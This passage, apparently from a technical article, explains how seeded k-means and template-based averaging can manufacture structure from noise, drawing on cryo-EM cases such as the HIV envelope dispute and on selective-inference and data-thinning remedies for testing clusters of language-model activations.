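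A rough calculation indicates how strong it is. Split n points of pure noise in d dimensions at random into two equal clusters, so that each cluster has n/2 points. A point's squared length is about d, and its own share of its centroid adds 2d/n to its inner product with that centroid. The remaining points add random amounts to its inner products with the two centroids, and the difference between these amounts has a standard deviation of about 2√(d/n). The point changes cluster only if this random difference outweighs its own contribution. The chance of that is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √(d/n). For 4,096 dimensions:

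| Points | Share that change cluster on the next pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | fewer than one in a billion |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 42% |

With 100 points, k-means would keep almost any random split it was given. Seeds make the assignments even more stable, because each point then starts on the side that fits it better. If the variances are unequal, the dimension d in the calculation becomes the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of their squares. This is smaller than the real dimension, so k-means has a weaker tendency to keep its starting assignments.

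Silva-Sánchez and Lederman (2025), in *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, prove that this can happen even when the data contain two real clusters. In their model, each coordinate of the true cluster centres has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ². They consider splits into two groups of roughly equal size, which includes nearly all possible splits when n is large. If σ² is greater than about n/2, and the dimension is large enough, then with high probability almost every split is a fixed point. Writing σ² = β²n/2, with β greater than 1, the dimension must exceed approximately

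β⁴n³ ln 2 / (β² − 1)²

For 40 points with σ² = 40, this is about 177,000 dimensions. The two true centres would then be about 94 noise standard deviations apart, making the clusters very distinct, but k-means would still return whatever split it started from. As dimensions are added, k-means becomes less able to find the clusters, even though they become easier to separate in principle.

The proof requires a split that doesn't depend on the data. A researcher who starts from seeds doesn't meet this requirement, because her first split depends on which activations lie nearest to each seed. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, prove that if σ² is greater than n and the dimension is at least of the order of n³, then with high probability *all* roughly balanced splits are fixed points at once. They remark that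 the result therefore also covers starts from given centres. Under these conditions, the first assignment produces a split that is already a fixed point, so k-means stops there and its converged output is the same as its one-pass output.

Typical activations are far from meeting these conditions. Ten thousand points would require trillions of dimensions, while Gemma 2-2B-it has 2,304. But the bounds are very conservative, as both papers acknowledge. In the rough calculation above, a single random split of 100 noise points is frozen in 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than 100³, which is a million. Bigger datasets fall between the cases covered by the two kinds of theorem. With ten thousand activations, k-means will usually move many points after the first pass, but many others will stay in their clusters because each point pulls its cluster's mean toward itself. This effect is strongest when there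 are many clusters with few members each.

### Hartigan's algorithm

Lederman and colleagues also prove that an older variant by John Hartigan avoids the freezing. Hartigan's algorithm considers one point at a time. It multiplies the squared distance from the point to its current centroid by |C|/(|C| − 1), and the squared distance to another centroid by |C|/(|C| + 1), where |C| is the current number of points in the respective cluster. If the second result is smaller, the point moves. The difference between the two results is exactly how much the move would change the total squared distance that k-means tries to minimise. The factors cancel the advantage that a point's current cluster gets from already containing it.

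On pure noise, the cancellation is complete on average. In the random split above, a point's expected squared distance is (1 − 2/n)dσ² to its own centroid and (1 + 2/n)dσ² to the other. Multiplying by Hartigan's factors makes both dσ². For the model with two real clusters, Lederman and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Hartigan's algorithm has no incorrect fixed points once the dimension is at least on the order of nσ⁴. The algorithm then reaches the true clusters from any starting split with no empty cluster.

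They compared the two algorithms on four real datasets, keeping the best of 500 starts for each. The scores below are normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the clusters match the known labels perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Data | Points | Dimensions | Clusters | Lloyd | Hartigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 400 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Newsgroup posts | 200 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
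| Newsgroup posts | 500 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Newsgroup posts | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Lloyd's algorithm did worse every time, on data with far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. The scores alone do not prove that freezing was the cause. In separate simulations with 20 points per cluster, reducing the data to a few dimensions before clustering also improved Lloyd's algorithm substantially, as expected if a point's influence on its own centroid was the problem.

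The results of Hartigan's algorithm can still depend on the seeds. When clusters are large, the factors it uses to adjust squared distances are close to 1 and it behaves like Lloyd's, so the simplex that 12 perpendicular seeds produce from unlimited noise remains a fixed point. Seeds can also affect the result on small datasets. In the earlier example of six points around a circle, the left-right split and the upper-lower split are both stable under Hartigan's rule. For instance, the point (2, −2) has an adjusted squared distance of 10.7 to the right-hand centroid and 13.3 to the left-hand one, so it stays on the right.

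### Many seeds on normalised data

For spherical k-means, Balanov and Bendory bound not only the average squared angle between seeds and centroids after one pass, but also the largest. With K random seeds in d dimensions, the largest shrinks at least as fast as

(ln K / K)^(2/(d−1))

The logarithm accounts for the largest gap left among the random seeds. In simulations with two to five dimensions and 400 to 2,000 seeds, both the average and the worst errors fell at the predicted rates. With enough seeds for the dimension, the effect is therefore likely to apply to every seed.

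They extend this to several passes with an argument from the 2025 journal version of the Gaussian mixture paper by Balanov and colleagues. If every pass leaves each centre with a cosine of at least 1 − ε to its previous position, then after T passes its cosine with the seed is at least

1 − T²ε

The square appears because the angles add up, and for small angles the cosine falls with the square of the angle. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.75 after five passes and 0 after ten. The bound holds only if movements stay small at every pass. Balanov and Bendory prove this only for the first pass, from random seeds, so in most dimensions the claim that many seeds persist over many passes remains conditional on that assumption.

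On a circle, the case d = 2, they can follow every pass exactly. The points nearest to a seed form an arc whose ends lie halfway to the neighbouring seeds, and the new centre is the midpoint of that arc. Its angle is therefore

(angle of left neighbour + 2 × own angle + angle of right neighbour) / 4

Repeating this evens out the gaps between centres, much as heat spreads around a ring. Only an evenly spaced arrangement stays unchanged. Each pass multiplies the unevenness of the gaps by at most cos²(π/K), so the number of passes needed to remove most of it grows in proportion to K². With 12 seeds, the pattern of unevenness that shrinks most slowly falls to about a third of its size in 14 or 15 passes. With 100 seeds, this takes about a thousand passes, and nearly three quarters of it would remain after 300, scikit-learn's default limit.

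The centres end up evenly spaced, but the seeds still determine how the whole arrangement is rotated, because the averaging rule keeps the sum of the angles constant. In the earlier example, the three seeds were at 0°, 45° and 90°. The first pass moves the outer two centres to about −56° and 146°, and further passes bring them to −75° and 165°, while the middle centre stays at 45°. The final alignments with the seeds are 0.26, 1.00 and 0.26. If the middle seed was "fear", the fear centroid would still match it perfectly after convergence, even though the data have no structure.

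Balanov and Bendory leave repeated passes in higher dimensions as an open problem.

### Weak real signals

Activations are unlikely to be pure noise, so it matters whether a real signal overcomes the influence of the seeds. Balanov and Bendory model a weak signal as a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are bell-shaped clouds of directions on a sphere. The parameter κ sets how tightly each cloud gathers around its centre, and at κ = 0 the data is spread evenly. For fixed seeds and small κ, they prove that the centroids after one pass differ from those on structureless data by an amount at most proportional to κ. The seeds therefore still largely determine the centroids after one pass, even though the data contains real clusters. In a simulation with 20 seeds and small κ, the average alignment with the seeds also remained high over repeated passes.

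For two Gaussian clusters, power iteration gives a rough estimate of how many passes are needed to find a real signal. Two equally weighted clusters of unit variance, centred at distance s on either side of zero, have a combined variance of 1 + s² along the line between their centres and 1 in every other direction. When the EM centres are close to zero, tanh(x) is nearly x, so an EM pass multiplies them by the covariance matrix S, as a k-means pass does. The part of a seed that points along the line between the clusters therefore grows by a factor of 1 + s² with each pass, relative to the rest.

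Suppose s is 0.3 and the difference between the two seeds has a cosine of 0.1 with the true line. The correct part then takes about 27 passes to become as large as the incorrect part. If EM succeeds, its final direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the seed difference. A high cosine would have been a sign that EM had not yet found the clusters, or never would.

Wu and Zhou show that if s is smaller than about (d/n)^(1/4), no statistical method can reliably distinguish the two clouds from a single standard Gaussian. For s = 0.3 in 4,096 dimensions, that threshold is roughly half a million points, ignoring constants.

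Balanov and colleagues prove a similar limit on speed for the problem with shifted images. When both the true image and the template are weak compared with the noise, EM corrects the average brightness in one pass, but takes at least on the order of 1/SNR passes to change the rest of the template by a fixed fraction. Here SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared length of the true image divided by the total noise variance.

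More passes can also make the estimate worse. The same authors hid a picture of Newton in 20,000 noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels, at an SNR of 0.005, and started EM from a picture of Einstein. The estimate first moved towards Newton, but after about 50 passes it began to deteriorate into noise. The likelihood rose throughout, and rose sharply around the time the deterioration began. EM was fitting the noise in that sample, so neither convergence nor a good fit guaranteed a better estimate. At much lower SNR, the estimate continued to resemble Einstein.

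Even when repeated passes settle on a real feature of the data, it may not be a pair of clusters. A single Gaussian cloud with variance 1 + s² along one line has the same covariance as the two weak clouds. EM with a fixed variance of 1 turns towards that line at the same rate in both cases, and when s is small, the centres also end up at nearly the same distance from zero.

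## Cases from electron microscopy

Structural biologists have also encountered this kind of error. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they determine a protein's shape by matching a very large number of images to a reference and then averaging them. In 2013, researchers publicly disputed whether one group studying an HIV protein had averaged images of the protein or images of noise.

### Why microscopists average images

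A microscopist freezes a protein solution in a thin layer of ice and photographs it with electrons. Electrons damage the protein, so she can use only a few. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Single-Particle Analysis* gives a typical dose of 40 to 70 electrons per square ångström (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The ice and the detector also add noise. *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual signal-to-noise ratio as 0.005 to 0.05, so the noise has 20 to 200 times the variance of the signal.

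Averaging N images of the same view divides the variance of the noise by N. If each image has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.005, the average of 20,000 perfectly aligned images would have a ratio of 100. But the molecules' positions and orientations are unknown, so the microscopist has to estimate how to shift and rotate each image before averaging. She usually compares the image with a reference, such as an earlier, coarser map, and chooses the alignment that fits best. With this much noise, the best fit may be the alignment where the noise happens to resemble the reference.

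### The Einstein-from-noise demonstration

The most extreme demonstration of this uses images that contain no signal. In the best-known version, published in 2009, Shatsky and colleagues generated 1,000 images of pure noise and used a photograph of Einstein as the reference. A program moved each image to the position where it correlated best with the photograph. The average of the moved images is a recognisable portrait of Einstein. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reprints the demonstration.

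For example, suppose the reference is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the noise consists of lists of four independent values with mean 0 and variance 1. The program can rotate each list by moving values from one end to the other. The best match puts the largest value first, so (0.2, −1.1, 1.4, 0.3) becomes (1.4, 0.3, 0.2, −1.1). The largest of the four values is 1.03 on average, and the four sum to 0 on average, so the average of many rotated lists approaches (1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34). This is the reference minus its mean, scaled up, and its cosine with the reference is 0.87.

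Larger images allow more possible shifts, so their best accidental matches with the reference are stronger. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and shifted copies of the reference are uncorrelated with each other. If the reference has length 1, its largest inner product with a noise image, over all shifts, averages about 3.85. After 1,000 images, the cosine between the average and the reference would be about 0.77, compared with a typical 0.01 without shifting the images. With a real photograph as the reference, the cosine would be somewhat lower, because its shifted copies resemble each other and give fewer independent chances of a match.

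In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) analyse the procedure for shifts, using white Gaussian noise (the pure noise of the earlier sections). They prove that every wave in the Fourier transform of the average ends up with the same phase as in the reference, which is why the outlines of the face appear. The mean squared error of the phases falls in proportion to 1/M for M images. For large images, it is also inversely proportional to the square of the wave's strength in the reference, so a wave twice as strong needs a quarter as many images to reach the same error. The strengths need not converge to those of the reference, but in the limit of very large images the average becomes a scaled copy of the reference.

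Balanov and colleagues prove that the average correlates positively with the reference whatever the statistics of the noise, Gaussian or not. For noise with mean zero, this is because the inner product between the average and the reference is the mean of the best matches. The best match in each image is at least as good as that image's average match over all positions, and those average matches themselves average to zero. The phases converge exactly only under stronger conditions, such as independent and identically distributed pixels in very large images.

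### The HIV envelope dispute

HIV enters cells using a surface protein called Env, a trimer made of three copies of the same unit. Antibodies that block the virus bind to Env, so vaccine designers want to know its shape. In *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues described a map with a resolution of about 11 Å. The map showed a cage-like structure with an empty space around the central axis. In 2013 they published a finer map in *PNAS*. Its databank entry, *Molecular Architecture of the Unliganded Membrane-Bound HIV-1 Envelope Glycoprotein Trimer* (Mao, Wang and Sodroski, 2013), lists the resolution as 6.0 Å.

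*PNAS* then published three objections and a reply. According to *Einstein from Noise*, the central question was whether the images contained the protein at all. Richard Henderson explained how selecting patches of a micrograph (a single microscope exposure) with a template can produce a convincing three-dimensional map from noise. Marin van Heel demonstrated the effect on micrographs of random noise. Sriram Subramaniam also disputed the structure, and his group was about to publish a different one.

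Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013) defended their structure by arguing for their method in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*. They select patches by correlation with a template, then align them with a different procedure, maximum likelihood, which starts from a featureless image. They argued that noise that happens to fit the template should not also fit the second criterion, so a structure that emerges from the second step must be real.

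They tested this on noise, using one view of the 11 Å map as the template to select 4,485 patches from 200 simulated noise micrographs and 4,591 from 218 real micrographs of ice that contained no protein. When they ran maximum-likelihood alignment on the simulated patches with one of the noise patches as the starting reference, nothing like the template appeared in more than 3,000 iterations.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The plain average of the selected noise patches, also used as a starting image, did reproduce the template, so the template had left a shared component in the patches. The second procedure may have failed to detect it. Wang and colleagues, from the same group, later found that the two-step method becomes unreliable at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.005. In their simulated boxes of 180 by 180 pixels, a signal that weak still has a length of roughly 13 standard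 deviations of the noise. By a rough calculation, strict selection leaves a component of only 4 or 5 standard deviations in each noise patch.

With more patches, a second procedure can find the component. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov and colleagues selected 200,000 patches from 1,000 noise micrographs, using views of a ribosome as templates in one experiment and views of the enzyme beta-galactosidase in another. A program that started without templates still recovered them from the selected noise. It did not have to estimate rotations, so its task was easier than the one Mao and colleagues had set. But Balanov and colleagues also selected 20,000 small volumes from three-dimensional noise, and a refinement program that did estimate orientations produced a volume that correlated with the template at 0.9.

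Grant, in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*, reported that three papers from the autumn of 2013 described similar structures of Env without the central cavity, and that some scientists wanted the earlier paper retracted. One of the three, *Prefusion structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein determined by cryo-electron microscopy* (Bartesaghi, Merk and colleagues, 2013), also reported a structure at about 6 Å resolution, but with three helices at the core of the trimer where Mao and colleagues had found a void. The other two came from one collaboration, which used X-ray crystallography as well as cryo-EM. Crystallography doesn't average separately aligned pictures of single molecules, so it could not have repeated the same mistake.

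The crystallographers had engineered their molecule to be stable, however, while Mao and colleagues had studied a precursor that the cell had not yet cut into its final parts. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) therefore left open whether the technique, the engineering or something else explained the disagreement. In *Cryo-EM Structure of Full-length HIV-1 Env*, Pan, Peng and colleagues (2020) ruled out the engineering as the cause. They took unmodified, fully cut Env from the surface of cells, held it in its closed form with an antibody fragment, and obtained a map at 4.6 Å. The part outside the membrane was essentially identical to the engineered version. Near the membrane, one long helix ended about ten residues earlier than in the engineered structure and continued as a thin link, a difference that a copy of that structure would not have shown. Later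 maps of the uncut precursor also have three helices at the centre.

The central cavity was therefore an error. The later structures cannot explain how it arose, but the noise experiments show that a template could have produced it from images containing no protein.

### Alignment, selection and assignment

A reference can influence an average when it is used to align each image, as in Einstein from noise, to select which patches of a micrograph to keep, as in particle picking, or to assign each data point to one of several averages, as in k-means and expectation-maximization (EM). All three favour noise that resembles the reference, but by different amounts. The table gives the average inner product between the reference and the noise that each procedure matches to it, for a reference of length 1 and noise of variance 1.

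| Procedure | Example | Average inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Best of 10,000 uncorrelated positions | 3.85 |
| Selection | Keep patches with an inner product above 3.8 | 4.03 |
| Assignment | Best of 12 perpendicular seeds | 1.63 |

The threshold of 3.8 comes from the ribosome experiment. With a single template, it would discard all but about one noise patch in 14,000. Clustering has a smaller effect per point because it must assign every point to a cluster and gives each only 12 chances of a good match. Selection also needs little data to reproduce a template. Each patch in that experiment had 48 by 48 pixels, or 2,304 values, the same number as an activation in Gemma 2-2B-it. The average of 1,000 noise patches that passed the threshold for one template would have a cosine of about 0.94 with that template.

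A safeguard against one of these mechanisms may not protect against another. For example, a researcher who keeps only the activations that score highly on an "anger" direction, then clusters them from random seeds, avoids biased seeds but still has a biased selection. Replacing the template with a trained detector does not guarantee an unbiased selection either. Balanov and colleagues ran Topaz, a widely used neural-network picker, on pure noise, and the patches it selected also led to reproducible structure.

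### More data and weak signals

*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) extends the analysis of alignment from shifts to rotations. In a Procrustes problem, each observation is a list of points in space. The researcher rotates or reflects each observation to match a template as closely as possible, then averages the results. The paper also covers observations that have lost a dimension, as microscope images have.

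In one dimension, the only changes allowed are leaving a list of numbers alone or flipping all its signs. Matching a noise list to the template means flipping its signs whenever its inner product with the template is negative. For noise of variance 1, the average of the matched lists converges to the template scaled to a length of about 0.80, the same result that k-means gives with two opposite seeds.

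In more dimensions, Yin and Ling prove that the expected average of pure noise is the template stretched or compressed along its own principal axes (the same singular vectors with different singular values). If the template extends equally along all the axes it occupies, the result is an exact scaled copy. As with one pass of k-means, adding observations reduces the random variation around this expected average but does not remove the template's imprint, so a researcher who repeated the analysis on fresh data would get the same structure again.

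A weak real signal hardly changes this. When the signal's amplitude η is small, it shifts the expected average from its pure-noise value by an amount proportional to η², provided the template occupies at least as many dimensions as each observation. In one dimension, this happens because a weak signal makes the choice of sign correct only slightly more often than chance, by an amount proportional to η. The signal therefore mostly cancels in the average, and the remainder is proportional to η².

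### Remedies in microscopy

Microscopists usually split their images into two halves at random and build a map from each half independently. They blur the starting reference, for example to 30 Å, so that it contains no finer detail. They compare the two maps at each level of detail and report the resolution as the finest level at which the maps still agree. Bartesaghi and colleagues counted a correlation of at least 0.143 as agreement. The two halves contain different noise, so detail finer than 30 Å should appear in both maps only if it comes from the molecule.

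The blurring is essential. If a researcher split the 1,000 noise images of the idealised example in half and aligned both halves to the same sharp portrait, the two averages would correlate at about 0.43, well above the threshold, and the correlation would rise with more images. Even with a blurred starting reference, both halves can share an error in the coarse shape, or a bias from the template used to select the patches before the split. *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) recommends limiting the resolution during alignment and keeping the halves independent, but warns that subtler biases can undermine both precautions.

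Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, measure how much false detail a particular analysis creates. They noted that microscopists had been reluctant to use the main safeguards against overfitting because these give less impressive resolutions. In their test, the researcher replaces everything finer than a chosen level in the original images with noise and repeats the whole analysis. Any agreement between the half-maps beyond that level must now come from the processing. If the correlation at some level is F with the original images and N with the substituted ones, the corrected value is

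(F − N) / (1 − N)

A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.375 if the substituted images give 0.2. The test detects fine detail that the analysis has made out of noise, including when the two halves were not truly independent. It leaves the coarse part of the images unchanged, so it cannot detect whether the coarse shape came from the reference.

A third remedy, baited reconstruction, can detect bias from both selection and alignment. The researcher deletes part of the reference, such as one helix, and uses the rest to find and align the images. If the images are noise, selection and alignment depend only on the pixels that the remaining reference covers, so independent noise in the deleted region cancels and the region stays blank in the average. If the helix reappears, it must have come from the data. Its return supports the rest of the structure only indirectly, by showing that the images contain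 something that accompanies it. Noise correlated between neighbouring pixels could also spread some of the reference into the gap, so a large deletion is safer than a small one.

### Comparing particle images with activations

Seeded clustering and cryo-EM can both produce features that are not there, because a reference helps decide which data go into an average and the researcher then compares the average with that reference. In both methods, agreement between two halves of the data cannot rule out a bias that both halves share.

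The comparison fails for noise because a microscope records a different random pattern each time, while a model that processes the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers mostly average over variation in other content, such as topic, grammar and word position. This variation is correlated across coordinates and larger in some directions than others. Averaging the activations nearest an "anger" seed might therefore produce a centroid that reflects a real property those texts share, such as dialogue or swearing, rather than anger. The theorems about pure noise don't describe this kind of error.

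Single activations are also far more informative than single particle images. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.005, a microscopist often cannot tell whether a patch contains a protein. Galeone and colleagues' classifier perfectly separated individual activations for questions about real things from those for questions about invented things. A researcher can also read the texts in a cluster, while a microscopist learns very little by looking harder at a noisy patch.

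Microscopists have the easier task in other respects. They can photograph ice without protein to see what their method produces when there is nothing to find. No text is free of content, so an equivalent sample of activations is harder to obtain, and the microscopy tests need some adaptation. Microscopists also know that a molecule with a definite shape exists, and crystallography gave them an independent way to determine that shape. Researchers who cluster activations have no independent measurement of "anger" to compare with their centroid, and the model may not represent anger as a cluster at all.

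## Statistical studies of testing clusters on the data that formed them

Without an independent measurement of "anger", a researcher might use a statistical test to check whether her anger and fear clusters really differ. An ordinary test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups had the same true mean. Researchers usually declare a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, so if no difference exists, they should be wrong only 5% of the time.

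That guarantee holds for groups chosen before anyone looked at the data. Clustering picks groups that are far apart in the data being tested. Using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it is called double dipping. Biologists often do this when they cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters, and much of the work on correcting the error comes from biology.

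### Why an ordinary test rejects too often

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, drew 200 numbers from a single bell curve, clustered them into two groups and compared the groups with a t-test. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were far too small, because clustering puts the low numbers in one group and the high numbers in the other. If the standard deviation is 1 and the split is at the mean, the averages of the two halves are about 1.60 apart, while the standard deviation within each half is only 0.60. For 200 numbers, this gives a t-statistic of about 18.7, and anything above 2 normally counts as significant. More data makes this worse, because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size.

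*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2022) and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) each simulate 2,000 datasets of 100 pure-noise points in a plane, form three clusters in each dataset, and test whether two of the clusters have different means. Both papers plot the p-values instead of stating a false-positive rate, and in both plots the ordinary test gives far too many small values. For k-means, a rough calculation puts the centroids about 1.8 apart, and the ordinary test rejects at any distance above 0.6, so it should reject almost every time. In the simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), an ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis in 85% to 100% of datasets.

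Testing clusters on the data that formed them can produce false positives even when the seeds are chosen in advance. In the earlier example with 10,000 noise vectors in 4,096 dimensions and 12 perpendicular seeds, each cluster has about 833 points. If points were assigned to clusters at random, the squared distance between two centroids would be about 9.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After one k-means pass, it is about 16.1. In an ordinary test, this would be overwhelming evidence of a difference between the clusters.

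### Selective inference for k-means

Selective inference corrects the p-value by comparing the observed result only with datasets that would have led to the same test. Chen and Witten assume that each data point is its own unknown true mean plus independent Gaussian noise, with the same known variance σ² in every direction. Their null hypothesis is that the average of the points' true means is the same in both clusters. If all the data come from one Gaussian distribution, the null hypothesis is true for any two clusters.

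Their p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the two centroids would be at least as far apart as observed, given that k-means makes the same assignments at every pass as it did on the observed data. To make the calculation manageable, they let only the distance φ between the centroids vary. As φ changes, all the points in one cluster move together along the line between the centroids, the points in the other cluster move the opposite way, and everything else stays fixed.

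At some distances, a point would change cluster during one of the passes. Let S be the set of distances at which no point does. The p-value is

p = P(φ is in S and at least as large as observed) ÷ P(φ is in S)

Before conditioning on S, φ is distributed as the length of a Gaussian vector with standard deviation σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) in each direction, where n₁ and n₂ are the cluster sizes. Requiring each point to stay with its centre gives a quadratic inequality in φ, so a computer can find S exactly.

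The correction can change the conclusion, as it does for the six points around a circle from the first section. With seeds at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the centroids are 4.22 apart. Suppose the noise variance is 4. The probability that φ exceeds t is exp(−t²/5.33), so the ordinary p-value is 0.036, which is significant. But if the clusters were moved until their centroids were less than 2.11 apart, (1, 3) and (−1, −3) would switch clusters, so S contains only distances above 2.11. These distances have a total probability of 0.43, so the selective p-value is 0.036/0.43, or about 0.08, which is not significant.

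This example uses seeds fixed in advance, whereas Chen and Witten start k-means from randomly chosen data points. Fixed seeds suit the method because they stay still as the clusters move. Chen and Gao say their test covers k-means from fixed initial centroids. The seeds must not depend on the activations being tested, and concept directions built from other texts meet this condition. If a researcher built the directions from the same activations, moving the clusters would also move the seeds, and the calculation would have to account for that.

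A researcher must also choose which clusters to compare without looking at the results. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (Yun and He, 2024) extends the test to several pairs at once and shows how to correct for some choices that depend on the data, such as testing the two closest clusters.

### Results on noise and on cells

For each of several dimensions between 2 and 100, Chen and Witten tested their method on 3,000 datasets of 150 noise points. The selective p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no real difference between the clusters. The method also controlled false positives when they estimated the noise variance from the data.

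Gao and colleagues tested real data by taking 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, and forming three clusters with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The ordinary p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of clusters, while the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they used 200 cells from each of three types, the clusters matched the types almost perfectly, and the selective p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷. Chen and Witten obtained similar results with k-means. With their test, they found no significant differences between five clusters formed from 1,000 memory T cells, but with the ordinary test, all five clusters were significantly different.

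The selective test can miss real differences, so a large p-value from it is weak evidence that no difference exists. Gao and colleagues clustered penguins by bill and flipper length and tested three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked well separated. The p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. In each case, moving the clusters slightly closer together would have changed the clustering, so the observed distance was close to the smallest one in S.

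A small p-value doesn't prove that separate groups exist. If the true means are spread evenly along a line, as they might be for activations that follow the dose of a painkiller, the two ends have different averages even though no gap separates them. Hivert and colleagues propose a test for this situation, which checks whether a variable's distribution has more than one peak.

Activations also do not fully meet the test's assumptions. For example, activations from tokens in the same text are not independent. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023) extends the method to dependent observations.

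### Splitting the sample

Gao and colleagues show that a common remedy for double dipping, forming a hypothesis on one half of the data and testing it on the other, does not work for clustering. They clustered half of a noise dataset, then gave each point in the other half the label of the nearest points in the first. An ordinary test on the second half still rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

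Splitting the data does not fully prevent double dipping, because the second half's values still determine which cluster each of its points joins, even though they don't affect the boundary. Suppose the first half of a one-dimensional noise dataset gives a boundary at 0. In the second half, the positive numbers go into one cluster and the negative numbers into the other, so the cluster averages are again about 1.60 apart.

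If the seeds are fixed in advance, the boundaries for the first pass are already independent of all the activations, so splitting the sample would add no protection to a one-pass analysis. The researcher needs labels that are independent of the values she averages.

### Gaussian data thinning

Data thinning produces such labels by splitting every data point into two noisy copies. If X is a Gaussian activation with covariance Σ, the researcher draws artificial noise Z with mean zero and the same covariance, independently of X. She then forms

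sorting copy = X + Z  
averaging copy = X − Z

The covariance between the copies is zero because it equals the covariance of X minus the covariance of Z, and those two are equal. Since the copies are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. She assigns the sorting copies to clusters and then averages the corresponding averaging copies within each cluster, whose noise had no influence on the assignments.

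On pure noise, the resulting centroids do not tend to resemble their seeds. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the seed alignment would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, compared with 0.58 for ordinary k-means with 10,000 points. A real difference between clusters can remain, because both copies have the true mean of X. But each copy has twice the noise variance, so weak clusters are harder to find.

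*Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) used thinning as a baseline for testing another type of clustering. When there was no real difference, the thinning test found one in 4.6% of 500 simulated datasets, close to the intended 5%. The paper notes that the test applies to the clusters found in the sorting copies, which may differ from those in the original data.

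### The unknown covariance

The main objection to thinning is that nobody knows the right covariance for Z. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* that if the data contain real clusters, the copies must be independent within each cluster. Otherwise, k-means could cut one real cluster in two, and the difference between the halves would carry over into the averaging copies. Z therefore needs the covariance within clusters, which the researcher can't calculate without knowing the clusters.

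Using the covariance of the whole dataset does not solve this, because that covariance also includes the differences between clusters, which makes Z too large. In simulations by Hivert and colleagues, using it caused false positives when k-means split one real cluster, and greatly reduced the chance of detecting real differences.

They also derive how an error in the variance affects a t-test on one-dimensional noise split into two clusters. If the true variance is σ² and Z has variance b², the correlation between the copies is

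ρ = (σ² − b²) / (σ² + b²)

and the t-statistic for n points is centred on ρ√n / √(π/2 − ρ²) instead of zero. This formula gives the following false-positive rates for a test at the 5% level:

| Points | Variance of Z 1% too low | Variance of Z 10% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 100% |

An error in the variance estimate that is harmless in a small study can thus invalidate a large one. For noise with equal variance in all directions, the centroids keep some of their positive alignment with the seeds if Z is too small, and align negatively if Z is too large. A researcher who counts only positive alignment as evidence is therefore safer overestimating the variance than underestimating it.

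The researcher must also account correctly for correlations between coordinates. Hivert and colleagues took 454 granulocytes (a type of white blood cell) from one donor, in which they expected no clusters. They thinned the activity counts of 500 genes using the version of thinning designed for such data, which treats each gene separately and ignores correlations between genes. After clustering, every test for a difference between clusters was a false positive. When they clustered and tested each gene on its own, the false positive rate fell to 5%. Adding independent noise to each coordinate of an activation could fail in the same way.

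Selective inference has a similar difficulty. Chen and Gao tried the k-means test of Chen and Witten with two estimates of the covariance. The first, based on the spread within the fitted clusters, was too small because k-means makes clusters compact, so the test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level. The second, the covariance of the whole dataset, avoided false positives, but in one setting the test detected only 18% of real differences, compared with 78% with the true covariance.

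One of several replies to the objection is to test a more modest null hypothesis, that all the data come from a single Gaussian cloud. Under that hypothesis, the covariance of the whole dataset is the right one to use, apart from estimation error. This test has less power, and a rejection may mean only that the activations are not Gaussian.

Another option is to estimate the covariance from separate data. Gao and colleagues used the 9,303 memory T cells they had left out of their clustering. Extra activations are easy to collect, but they may contain the same unknown clusters, which would inflate the estimate.

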